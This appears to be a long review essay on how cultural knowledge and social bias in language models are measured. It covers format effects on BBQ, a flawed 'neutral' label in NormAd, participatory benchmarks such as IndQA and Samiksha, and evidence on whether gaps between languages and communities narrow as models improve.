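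The main analysis covered ten open-weight models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about gender, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a gap of about 0.01 when the researchers asked about one group at a time and 0.23 when they asked it to compare groups. The gap in comparisons fell to 0.02 when they stopped telling the model to reason step by step. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on these two choices. When a passage contained enough information to determine the right answer, results did not differ significantly between questions about one group and comparisons.

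The choice of benchmark also changed which group the models favored. They gave stereotypical answers on BBQ, tended to favor women when one group would gain an advantage, and usually attributed toxic statements to men. Test design also affected whether larger models had larger gender gaps. Among 12 models, they did on three of the five benchmarks when comparing groups, but on only one when considering a single group.

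Marcuzzi and colleagues then let the models decline to answer, and conclude that this made little difference to the preferences in the remaining answers. Their BBQ results do not fit this conclusion well. The models declined at least 80% of the BBQ comparisons, and in nine of the ten cases the remaining answers became more balanced. Qwen3.6's gap, for example, fell from 0.34 to 0.05. On StereoSet and RedditBias, where models declined less often, the preferences mostly persisted.

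GPT-4o always chose the neutral midpoint, so its answers do not settle whether it values lives equally. Offering a neutral option shows whether a model picks a side when it doesn't have to, while forcing a choice shows how it breaks ties. Which of these matters more depends on the use.

Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend using comparisons to look for hidden bias but avoiding them in real decisions where possible. A clinic checking eligibility for a service can assess each patient separately, but a school with one vacancy and two applicants must compare them if the model approves both. The study covered only English, and one of its five main benchmarks was StereoSet, in which Blodgett and colleagues had found problems.

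### What "neutral" means in NormAd

Averaging over many formats can reduce the effect of any one of them, but it cannot correct a mistake in the answer key. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) identifies a serious problem with the answer key of NormAd-ETI, a set of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model must say whether someone's behavior is acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neither". The easiest version of the prompt states a rule of etiquette, a harder one gives the country and a general value, and the hardest gives only the country. Models score lower with less context, which looks like a lack of cultural knowledge.

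The benchmark's "neutral" items pair a story with an unrelated rule, although the label suggests behavior that is neither good nor bad. In one item, a guest greets a host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly and avoiding old clothes. The correct answer is "neither" because the rule does not apply. But when the prompt names only a country and omits the rule, the benchmark marks a model wrong for sensibly calling the guest's behavior acceptable. About 30% of the benchmark's items have this problem.

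The results for two recent models show how much it matters.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All items, with the rule | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| All items, with only the country | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| Acceptable behavior, with only the country | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Unacceptable behavior, with only the country | 62.3% | 91.4% |
| Neutral items, with only the country | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A model given only the country would score 69.5% if it got every "yes" and "no" item right but never answered "neither". Gemini came close to that score, getting about 94% of the "yes" and "no" items right. GPT-5.6 Luna got about 80% of them right, and its main weakness was accepting behavior that breaks a local norm. The overall score makes Gemini look much worse than it is and does not show this weakness in GPT-5.6 Luna.

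Singh and colleagues tried asking separately whether the rule applies and whether the behavior is acceptable. They scored each question with Youden's $J$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For relevance, it is

$$J = \text{share of irrelevant rules recognized} + \text{share of relevant rules recognized} - 1$$

The seven models tested averaged 0.629 for relevance and 0.876 for acceptability when the prompt included the rule. When the prompt gave only the country, relevance fell to 0.045 and acceptability to 0.534. Relevance was almost certain to fall close to zero, because nobody can judge whether a rule applies without seeing it. The fall in acceptability is better evidence that the models lack cultural knowledge, although the benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

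Asking separate questions worked well for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini. The five small open models confused the two questions and often answered that a rule did not apply when someone had broken it. Even when given the rule, they answered this way about 38 percentage points more often for unacceptable behavior than for acceptable behavior.

AlKhamissi and colleagues had listed NormAd as having four of their six flaws, but none of the six covers this problem. A general checklist is useful, but finding it required tracing how the benchmark's creators produced each label.

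### What better sampling can and cannot fix

Several critics of current tests agree that imperfect tests are still useful. Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make cultural evaluations "fundamentally invalid". Blodgett and colleagues worried that their audit might discourage people from testing models at all. Bagheri Nezhad treats stand-ins for culture, such as nationality or survey answers, as partial views of it that still have some use.

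The reply is most convincing when tests are used to find failures. If a model accepts a taxi driver's polite offer of a free ride, it has misunderstood the offer, even if many other items in the benchmark are flawed. One sound item can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

Flawed tests make it harder to track progress. If a new model scores higher than an old one on the same test, the gain may reflect real improvement, but only if the flaws affect both models equally. When Singh and colleagues added a clause to the NormAd prompt that allowed the answer "neither" without explaining what it meant, the share of neutral items that models got right rose from 47% to 66%. A new model that was simply more willing to answer "neither" would therefore seem to understand etiquette better.

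Better sampling can address several of the criticisms. Researchers can gather material from people who rarely post online, recruit annotators from different regions and social classes, and repeat each question in many formats. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested some models with 54 versions of their prompts. Eriksson and colleagues varied the scale and language of their questions. They also registered predictions for most of their models in advance, as Khan and colleagues recommend. Their finding that models underestimate cultural differences is therefore much harder to dismiss as a product of the format than a result from one questionnaire in one format.

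A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not change what researchers are estimating. If NormAd had ten times as many stories of the same kinds, a model that never answered "neither" still could not score above 69.5%. A thousand more annotators would not settle whether a hiring test should compare applicants or consider each one alone, or whether the most common answer is the right one when members of a culture disagree. However large the sample, researchers also need evidence from outside a test to establish whether its scores predict how a model will treat people in practice.

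## The case for designing evaluations with experts and affected communities

A larger sample cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing, so some researchers want domain experts and affected communities to help design the tests. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Choosing what to test, and what counts as a good answer, requires judgments about meaning and harm.
2. Developers often lack the knowledge to make these judgments.
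3. Experts and affected people each have part of that knowledge.
4. They should therefore help define the test as well as label its answers.

The argument is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence that participation makes test scores more accurate.

### How well the argument holds up

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an imagined example of the kind of judgment involved. A woman in India tells a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English that the law on domestic violence lets her complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate.

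This answer might get full marks on a test of legal knowledge, but it would not on a test of whether it helps her, because it ignores what she said about jail. The post suggests better replies, such as giving her the number of a confidential women's helpline or explaining that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him. Whoever writes the scoring criteria has to decide how much that difference matters.

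Tests of fact also involve such decisions. If a benchmark accepts only answers verifiable in an archive, its designers have chosen to leave out oral tradition and contested history. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) asks them to state that choice openly. Other facts need much less interpretation. Anyone can look up a country's legal drinking age, for example, without consulting its residents.

It is less clear how often developers lack the knowledge they need. Some of the worst faults in existing benchmarks came from carelessness. For example, developers could have seen without consulting a community that a sentence about Norwegian salmon is a poor test of racial stereotypes. Developers can also hire people who know a culture well, but teams that don't may miss a lot. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hall and colleagues in which annotators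 from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical depictions of it as representative.

Evaluators from the right country may still lack the relevant cultural knowledge. At a workshop in Pakistan run by Qadri and colleagues, one participant said that people in Skardu celebrate the holiday of Nauroz for ten days, with contests to break each other's eggs. Another described music and sports. A third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi.

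Experts and affected people know things that developers don't, but neither group is a reliable judge of everything. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users rated answers from language models above answers from therapists on every dimension. The models' answers may have been better, but the ratings cannot establish this, because earlier research found that fluent writing sometimes sways users more than accurate content does. Long experience of therapy did not make users more critical, and those with more than ten years of it rated one of the models, Llama, more positively.

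Experts and affected people can contribute more of what they know by helping to design an evaluation than by only grading answers, because graders can report only on what they are asked about. One participant in Pakistan objected to an AI-generated image of women wearing jewelry at a press club. The participant said that women go there to protest, but these women looked as if they were at a picnic. A grader asked only whether the building looked right could not have recorded that objection.

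The three projects described below show that participants raise points developers might miss, but not that the resulting scores are more accurate. The best evidence for involving experts and affected people would come from having two teams test the same models, one with their help and one without, and checking which team's scores better predicted users' experiences. None of the projects made this comparison.

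### More accurate tests and a right to a say

Supporters of participation often also argue on moral grounds that people have a right to a say in how developers judge a system that describes or serves them. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that the power to define good performance "should not sit with a small group of institutions" far from where people use the systems. *Whose Facts Count?* cites a 1989 argument by the psychologist Samuel Messick that evaluating a test includes assessing the social consequences of its use. If a high score persuades a clinic to adopt a chatbot, for example, that decision affects the clinic's patients.

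Someone can make an evaluation more accurate without having a right to a say in it, as a foreign linguist might with a test of Malayalam. A patient might have that right even if her input didn't change any scores.

Making a test accurate and giving a community its say can also conflict. Participants in the Pakistan workshop argued about whether images of their cities should look "very clean" or include the electricity poles. One participant predicted that ambassadors would want the best possible images of the country, while the group wanted stray cats and poles. If a community chose the clean version, the test would reflect its wishes but reward less accurate images.

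*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) also distinguishes what community members know from how they want their culture to appear. Both can reasonably go into a rubric. Factual criteria can be checked against evidence, but including preferences requires deciding whose to follow.

### IndQA: experts write the questions and the scoring rules

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life. OpenAI created it with 261 experts, including a Kannada dictionary editor, a Malayalam poet and a chess grandmaster. The questions cover ten subjects, from food to law, in 12 languages, one of which is Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

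The experts drafted difficult questions about their own regions and specialties, in languages they speak at a native level. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a weighted rubric. Other experts reviewed the material and asked for corrections before approving it. An automated judge then checks which criteria a model's answer meets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for the criteria met}}{\text{total points available}}$$

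Suppose a Malayalam question asks which way a guest should fold the banana leaf after a feast, and why. The criteria, points and answers here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the fold tells the host | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Distinguishes a wedding from a funeral | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions that families differ | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Uses natural Malayalam | 1 | Not met | Met |
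| Score | 10 | 70% | 60% |

Answer B gives the rule but misses its meaning. If all four criteria counted equally, B would score higher, 75% to 50%. The expert's opinion that the meaning matters most therefore determines which answer scores higher, which gives the expert a much larger role than checking someone else's answer key.

OpenAI also tested each question on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5). It kept only the questions that most of these models failed. This leaves room for future models to improve, but it makes comparisons between models less fair.

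Keeping only the questions that a model fails puts that model at a disadvantage. As an extreme case, suppose two equally good models each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and 450 of those are the same questions. If a developer keeps only the 400 questions that the first model failed, that model scores 0%. The second model answers 150 of the 400 correctly and scores 37.5%, so it appears far better. IndQA's filter was milder because it kept questions that a majority of several models failed, and its rubrics give partial credit. Even so, OpenAI warns that the filter could put its own models at a disadvantage against those of other companies.

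Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists the scores at launch as 34.9% for GPT-5, 34.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4 and 28.1% for OpenAI's o3. The filter could easily account for Grok 4's tiny lead over o3, and GPT-5's small lead over Gemini might have been larger without it.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track improvement within a family of models, but the filter can distort that too. OpenAI used GPT-4o, which scored 20.3%, more fully in the filtering than GPT-5, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the choice of questions. However, the older GPT-4 Turbo scored only 12.1%, and OpenAI doesn't list it among the models used in the filter. The filter may still have lowered its score, since it probably shared some of GPT-4o's weaknesses, but OpenAI's models do seem to have improved.

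OpenAI selected the test questions for difficulty, so GPT-5's score of 34.9% doesn't mean that it would fail most ordinary questions about India. This selection may also have favored questions with eccentric ideal answers, since models would tend to fail those too. Peer review should have caught some of them, but the process had no stage where ordinary users judged whether an answer was useful to them.

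### Samiksha: from interviews to health questions

Samiksha, which Hamna and colleagues piloted in India in mid-2025, gave ordinary users a much larger role. It was a joint project of Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an organization that pays people to create data for AI.

The researchers first interviewed representatives of five civil-society organizations that work on health, four of which already had chatbots. They asked what people want to know and what good and bad answers look like. They grouped the replies into eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, plus a category for everything else.

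Karya then recruited 15 paid data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each wrote about 50 questions that they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, giving 810 in total. Many were as much about family as about medicine. One worker wrote that older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth, while doctors at the hospital prevent it, and asked what to do. The researchers' examples influenced some of the questions, and an example about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites.

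Three models answered all 810 questions: Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, Llama-3.1-405B from Meta, and Sarvam-M, a much smaller model built for Indian languages. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs and chose the one they personally preferred. There was no answer key, partly because writing one would have taken a lot of expert time and partly because many questions had no single right answer.

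Qwen3 ranked first, Sarvam-M second and Llama-3.1 last in both the average ratings and the pairwise comparisons. The workers strongly preferred Qwen3 in Hindi and Kannada, but only slightly in Malayalam. The ranking measures their preferences, not the medical safety of the answers. They felt confident judging clarity and relevance but said accuracy was difficult to judge, even though they were asked only for a general impression.

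The pilot also shows that advice gathered in interviews may not be reflected in the scores. The organizations said that a good reply should often begin by asking for missing details, but the pilot could not properly assess this because it tested one question and one answer at a time. They also stressed sensitivity to users' social and family circumstances, which none of the four criteria measured separately.

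Bhat, Hamna and colleagues corrected part of this in *Samiksha*, a much larger version with 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in 11 languages. Fourteen organizations advised on it. Raters now also judged how well each answer showed an understanding of their local context. On this criterion, scored from 1 to 3, the best and worst models were 0.30 points apart, the widest gap on any of the four criteria.

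The researchers also replaced the question about accuracy with one about trust. Raters could say that they trusted an answer completely, would trust it after checking it, or wanted an expert to check it. Non-experts can answer this question more easily, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because people can trust a false answer. Still, some legal answers scored well for language and content but poorly for trust.

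In the larger study, people rated 14 models. GPT-5 came last when they scored answers one at a time and second when they compared answers in pairs. The scoring rule may partly explain the difference. For content and for language, an answer got 3 points if the rater ticked no faults, 2 for one fault and 1 for two or more. GPT-5 tended to write long answers full of jargon, which gave raters more faults to tick, though they might still have preferred its answer overall. Involving native speakers did not settle which model was better, because they made both sets of judgments and the ranking still depended on how the researchers asked for them.

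### Workshops on images of South Asia

Qadri and colleagues gave participants the most freedom, but they studied image models. They acknowledge that how to evaluate text this way remains an open question.

Researchers recruited 11 people in Pakistan, 11 in Sri Lanka and 15 in India through local partners, seeking a mix of people across each country's social divisions. Participants first suggested images they would know how to judge, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and participants commented on them individually. The participants then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours, where they also rewrote prompts and tried again.

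The researchers sorted the comments into five kinds of judgment, including incorrectness, missingness and specificity. Incorrectness is the simplest, such as getting the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong. Missingness is the absence of things people expect to see. A Sri Lankan participant noticed that there were never any beaches, although the country is an island. Specificity is whether a detail belongs to the right group within a culture, for example whether a sari is tied in the Marathi style or a northern one.

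An image can pass all three of these checks and still be incoherent. One image showed people boating at a Sikh temple, which an Indian participant said never happens. Connotation is what an image suggests about people. Many Pakistani men have beards, so showing a bearded man is not a mistake, but participants saw a Western stereotype when every man in the images had a beard.

Evaluators can check an image of a tower with little more than a photograph for comparison, but they need to know unwritten rules to judge coherence and connotation. Participants often could not explain their objections beyond saying that an image had the wrong "vibe". This limits what any rubric can capture, even one that a community has helped to write. Discussion sometimes helped because participants could question one another, but some disagreements remained.

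The five categories are not a finished test. Qadri and colleagues derived them from what 37 people said and did not check whether new groups would apply them consistently. They also accept that the method is hard to scale. It is best suited to finding out which questions a larger test should include.

### What experts and other users each contributed

The three projects gave participants different amounts of control.

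| | IndQA | Samiksha pilot | South Asian workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Text | Text | Images |
| Who wrote the prompts | Experts | Data workers, on topics from the interviews | Participants |
| Who set the criteria | Experts, for each question | Researchers, using advice from five organizations | Participants, with researchers grouping their comments afterward |
| Who judged the output | Automated judge | Data workers and automated judges | Participants |
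| Result | Percentage score | Ratings and rankings | Description of what people notice |

Professional expertise was most useful for spotting dangers that a user might not recognize. For the larger version of Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues held workshops on health, education and finance with 11 experts from six civil-society organizations. The health experts objected to answers that told someone with an urgent problem to see a doctor but also suggested yoga or home remedies. Such an answer might seem kind and thorough to a frightened patient, who might try the yoga or home remedies first and delay essential care.

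The finance experts noticed that models tended to respond as if people understood financial terms and could use a bank. They said that most people in the communities they serve, especially rural women, rely on informal borrowing and saving. An expert from Nagaland, in India's northeast, said that models recommended courses in digital technology, but young people there often hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. These experts may have learned this more from years of contact with clients than from formal training.

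The data workers contributed everyday problems that are unlikely to appear in a medical exam. They could also tell whether a reply sounded natural and whether someone like them could act on it. When Bhat and colleagues reviewed low-rated answers, they found Bengali replies that recommended Bangladeshi payment services to people in India. A finance expert who did not read Bengali might have missed this.

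Neither group could replace the other. In the pilot, the organizations' representatives repeatedly said that their own observations were no substitute for hearing from users. One representative favored a reassuring reply even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety.

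The Collective Intelligence Project writes that domain experts later confirmed the community ratings matched their own judgment. The workshops that Bhat and colleagues describe could not establish this, because the experts discussed only a few answers, mostly in English. A proper test would require doctors who speak each language to rate a random sample of the same answers without seeing the workers' scores.

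Other developers are adopting parts of this approach. Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* describes a set of more than 8,000 questions in seven African languages, written with 155 experts. Anthropic is working with Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Indian nonprofits on tests of agriculture and law.

### What researchers at Dagstuhl asked for

In January 2025, 28 people met for two and a half days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars, to discuss culture and generative AI. They included computer scientists, anthropologists, historians and specialists in music and architecture. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025) reports what the participants wanted. The seminar did not test any methods, and it does not provide independent support for the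 projects above, because Qadri helped organize it and one of Samiksha's researchers took part.

The participants wanted a shared vocabulary because they had found that even "good" and "bad" meant different things in different disciplines. They also wanted evaluations to combine numbers with qualitative evidence. One group imagined a technical expert and a qualitative researcher negotiating each step of development together. Social scientists complained that computer scientists often misunderstand or misuse their methods. Consulting social scientists only at the end would do little to fix this.

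Two proposals suggest how this might work. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) recommends pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which affected communities and users decide what counts as evidence and success. *MonitrLLM* (2026) uses real conversations instead of prepared questions. Users submit the full transcript, along with their goal, the outcome and how satisfied they were. Developers could then learn about tasks that nobody had thought to test.

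The Dagstuhl participants also thought that contributing data should improve people's incomes. In the Samiksha pilot, data workers earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation task. The organizations received nothing, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them in future. The Dagstuhl participants also did not want the work of identifying harm to fall on those most likely to suffer it. This is difficult to reconcile with asking affected communities to find the insults in a model's output, because they are often the best at recognizing them.

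They disagreed about whether models need more cultural data or richer context for the data they have. Some also questioned whether developers should include every part of a culture in a model or benchmark. Biega and colleagues report a call for "cultural protocols", guidelines on what to include and leave out. If people have a right to a say in a test, they arguably also have a right to refuse it. A community might know how a model should describe a private ritual and still not want the model to describe it.

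## Do the gaps shrink as models get stronger?

Stronger models answer more questions about local culture correctly, and some of the languages that recent models handled worst have gained the most. But this evidence comes mostly from widely used languages. For communities that have written little online, even the best models in the largest 2026 test were wrong more often than right.

### Three measures of progress

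A new model can make progress by raising the average score, narrowing the gap between groups or raising the lowest group's score, and it can do one of these without the others. Suppose an old model and three possible successors answer questions about communities A, B and C. These percentages are invented.

| | A | B | C | Average | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
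| Successor 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Successor 2 | 90 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 50 | 40 |
| Successor 3 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Successor 1 has a better average than the old model but is useless to people in C. Successor 2 is better for everybody, but it improves most for people in A, who already had the best answers. Successor 3 has the smallest gap, but nobody is better off.

The minimum matters most for someone in community C asking about a funeral custom. The gap matters more when people compete, for example when students from all three communities use the model to prepare for the same exam.

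### GPT models in eleven languages

The clearest evidence of progress comes from a benchmark of short factual questions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, gave 21 models 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote them from local sources, and each has one answer that people can check. The main score combines $C$, the share of all questions a model gets right, with $A$, the share it gets right among those it attempts:

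$$F = \frac{2 \times C \times A}{C + A}$$

| | Overall | Highest language | Lowest language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 58.5 (French) | 30.1 (Japanese) | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9 | 62.6 (Russian) | 38.3 (Chinese) | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 (French) | 44.5 (Chinese) | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 79.7 (French) | 52.8 (Japanese) | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 67.8 (French) | 35.5 (Japanese) | 32.3 |
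| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 68.9 (French) | 11.3 (Chinese) | 57.6 |

The three GPT models improved on all three measures. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, scores rose by 17.9 points in Japanese and 15.8 in Korean, but by only 3.5 in Spanish and 1.9 in Portuguese. The gains varied less across types of knowledge, ranging from 8.2 points for language and expression to 11.8 for history and collective memory, which had been the weakest type.

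Scores on social norms and customs rose by 11.3 points, but Eriksson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5 at estimating everyday norms across 90 societies. These results are compatible because a model can learn the name of a mourning custom without knowing how much people mind someone talking on a bus.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was 13.1 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and did better in all 11 languages. It was therefore the better choice for speakers of each language, even though its scores varied more between languages than GPT-5.5's did.

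Part of Gemini's lead may come from the design of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the automated judge, though it only had to compare answers with a key. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 and two Chinese models to gauge difficulty, so reviewers may have revised or replaced questions that were easy for GPT-5. As with IndQA's filter, this could put other GPT models at a disadvantage and exaggerate the progress from one GPT model to the next.

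The two Claude models show how a single score can mislead. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, mainly because it gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions, up from 17.8%. When it did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, up from 58.5%. Its score fell from 43.9 to 11.3 in Chinese and from 51.0 to 16.9 in Thai, but rose by more than 12 points in Indonesian and Portuguese. If most of the missing answers were in Chinese and Thai, the new model may have become more cautious in those languages without knowing less, though users who asked in Chinese would still have received fewer correct answers.

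The gap between languages also depends on how hard each language's questions are. According to Chen and colleagues, the Thai and Portuguese questions were easier than average and the Japanese ones harder. Changes from one model to the next are more informative, because every model answered the same questions. But nine of the 11 languages have fewer than 100 questions, so small changes may be noise. The benchmark also leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish, and has no language as poorly documented as Igbo.

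### What a riddle requires

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more of the communities where models are likely to be weakest. Its 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. A second native speaker checked every riddle. Native speakers also scored more than half of the models' answers, and fixed rules and two automated judges scored nearly all the rest.

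One German riddle reads "Name des deutschen 9/11", or "Name of the German 9/11". An American reader would think of September 11, but Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 means November 9. Several turning points in German history fell on that date, including the Nazi pogrom of 1938 and the opening of the Berlin Wall in 1989. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate".

The models that answered wrongly failed at different steps in this chain. One named the attacks of September 11, 2001, so it never switched the day and month. Another answered "9. November", which is the right date but not its name. A third named the Reichstag fire of 1933, a famous event from German history with no connection to the date. A model could have answered from memory if the question had been what Germans call November 9.

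Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.4% of the riddles right, GPT-5.5 got 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came third with 66.0%. Most of the 28 model configurations scored below 40%.

The eight hardest communities were speakers of Swahili in Kenya, Afaan Oromo in Ethiopia, Yoruba in Nigeria, Sudanese Arabic, Luganda and Lumasaba in Uganda, and Buginese and Mongondow in Indonesia. Gemini averaged 43% across these eight and GPT-5.5 39%. No model got more than 22% right in Lumasaba or Mongondow, so Gemini scored at least 57 points lower in each than it did overall.

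Some of this difference may reflect the writers. Usually only one or two people wrote a community's riddles, and nearly half of the writers who answered a survey had tried riddles out on AI tools to judge their difficulty. A writer who enjoyed defeating a chatbot could lower the models' scores for a whole community. But who volunteered probably doesn't explain the general pattern, because accuracy also fell steadily as the amount of online text in a language decreased. Across all models, accuracy was 37.0% for languages with the most web pages and 12.7% for those with the fewest.

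Nguyen and colleagues also translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English and gave them to five models. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%, while the same models got about 69% right in communities with well-documented languages. Translation therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap. This counts against the idea that weak skills in these languages hide most of the models' local knowledge. It doesn't refute the idea, because translation can remove the wordplay or local term that made a riddle solvable.

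Models can also perform unevenly on material from different communities that use the same language. Accuracy averaged 46.3% on Chinese riddles from Singapore but 28.5% on those from mainland China, although both sets use the same script.

### Practical tasks and web search

Everyday requests often require several pieces of local knowledge. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 such tasks in 14 languages. In one, a person in China wants to send flowers in late August. The model has to work out from the date which festival is coming, recall its customs, and choose flowers with a suitable meaning.

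The best result was 44.48%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The benchmark is dated April 2026 but tested models from an August 2025 leaderboard, so this score is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is also a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers made tasks harder if older models could solve them and removed any that all 15 tested configurations got right.

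The tasks may also reflect a Chinese view of the other cultures. Chinese volunteers who had studied English, Spanish, Korean and Japanese for years wrote the tasks in those languages, and some of the other material came from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. A task about Spain, for example, might test what a Chinese visitor notices there.

Letting models search the web to fill gaps in their knowledge has had mixed results. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these tasks by 6.59 points but did little for Alibaba's Qwen models. On Chen and colleagues' factual questions, it raised GPT-5.2's score by 4 to 5 points and left DeepSeek-V3.2's unchanged. On the riddles, it lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points.

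Nguyen and colleagues suggest that search can strengthen the most familiar association with a clue. One riddle from Kenya refers to the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models answered with the railway itself. A search for the nickname would mostly return pages about the railway, which would not help a model that had overlooked the word "home". The explanation fits the errors well, but nobody has tested it directly, and each configuration answered the riddles only once.

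### Noticing what the user did not ask about

A traveler who doesn't know about a taboo won't ask about it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models raise such problems themselves. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, and two native speakers per country made the final selection. Each scenario hides one problem in a longer request. For example, a user in Türkiye might mention in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which is considered disrespectful there. The score is the share of relevant replies that point out the problem.

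Ten leading models recognized the problems 83.2% of the time when asked about them in short, direct questions, but only 49.9% of the time when the same problems appeared in the longer requests. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did about equally well on the direct questions (84.9% and 83.9%), but in the longer requests GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% and Grok 25.4%. However, the score favors models that volunteer warnings, which some users would find tiresome.

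The ten models' average recognition rate was 69.5% for the United States, 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India. The results for individual models suggest how such gaps might change as models improve.

| | Average | Highest country | Lowest country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.5 | 25.0 (United States) | 3.1 (United Arab Emirates) | 21.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 25.4 | 56.0 (United States) | 14.0 (India) | 42.0 |
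| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.4 | 84.0 (United States) | 41.0 (India) | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 85.0 (United States) | 52.0 (Türkiye) | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1 | 90.0 (United States) | 63.0 (India) | 27.0 |

The weakest model has the smallest gap because it detects almost nothing anywhere. The gap is widest for models that do well on the United States but not elsewhere. It is smaller for the strongest models, partly because a score of 90% leaves little room for improvement. The models come from different companies and are not successive versions of one model, so the table cannot show that any single line of models follows this pattern. If many do, the gap would widen and then narrow even if developers did nothing to reduce it.

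### Larger models compared with smaller ones

This pattern may help explain why studies of model size are less encouraging than the GPT results. *CultureForest* (2026) tested reasoning about cultural norms. Larger models had higher average scores, but the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries or regions did not shrink, and in one setting it grew. Extra reasoning before answering raised scores slightly but widened the gap on the easy and medium questions.

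*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that larger open-weight models correctly answered more questions that need no regional knowledge, but it found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and other languages narrowed on these questions. Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat better trend on cultural questions, where local-language performance improved relative to English as models got larger in most of the model families they compared.

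The ranking of languages by difficulty seems harder to change than the scores. According to *DEPART* (2026), largely the same languages are difficult for different models, and the ranking follows the amount of digital material available in each language.

Increasing model size also does not seem to reliably reduce unequal treatment of social groups. Le Jeune and colleagues found that more capable models did not produce fewer harmful stereotypes. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that larger open-weight models protect demographic groups better on average but less equally.

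Model size is only a rough measure of progress over time, because newer models also have newer data and different training. A developer could narrow a gap by adding good Yoruba material without making its model larger.

### Do national and regional models do better?

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, each on its own country's scenarios. The best, South Korea's EXAONE-236B, noticed 30% of the problems, while the ten leading models averaged 59.8% on the same scenarios.

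This is partly a comparison of large models with small ones, since 12 of the 27 had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But EXAONE is not small, and it did better on Korea than Llama 4 Maverick (11%) and Mistral Large 3 (18%) but far worse than Qwen3.5-397B (73%), a Chinese model. Local training may have given EXAONE some advantage, but general ability apparently mattered more.

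In the riddle test, regional versions of the small Tiny Aya model did not differ significantly from one another in any region. A version of Qwen adapted for Southeast Asia scored 5.5 points higher than a standard Qwen model of the same size. Its advantage was not significantly larger in Southeast Asia than elsewhere, so the extra training seems to have improved the model generally.

On Chen and colleagues' French questions, however, the French-oriented CroissantLLM scored 13.1, compared with 3.6 for a general model of about the same size. Both scores are very low, and there were only 84 questions.

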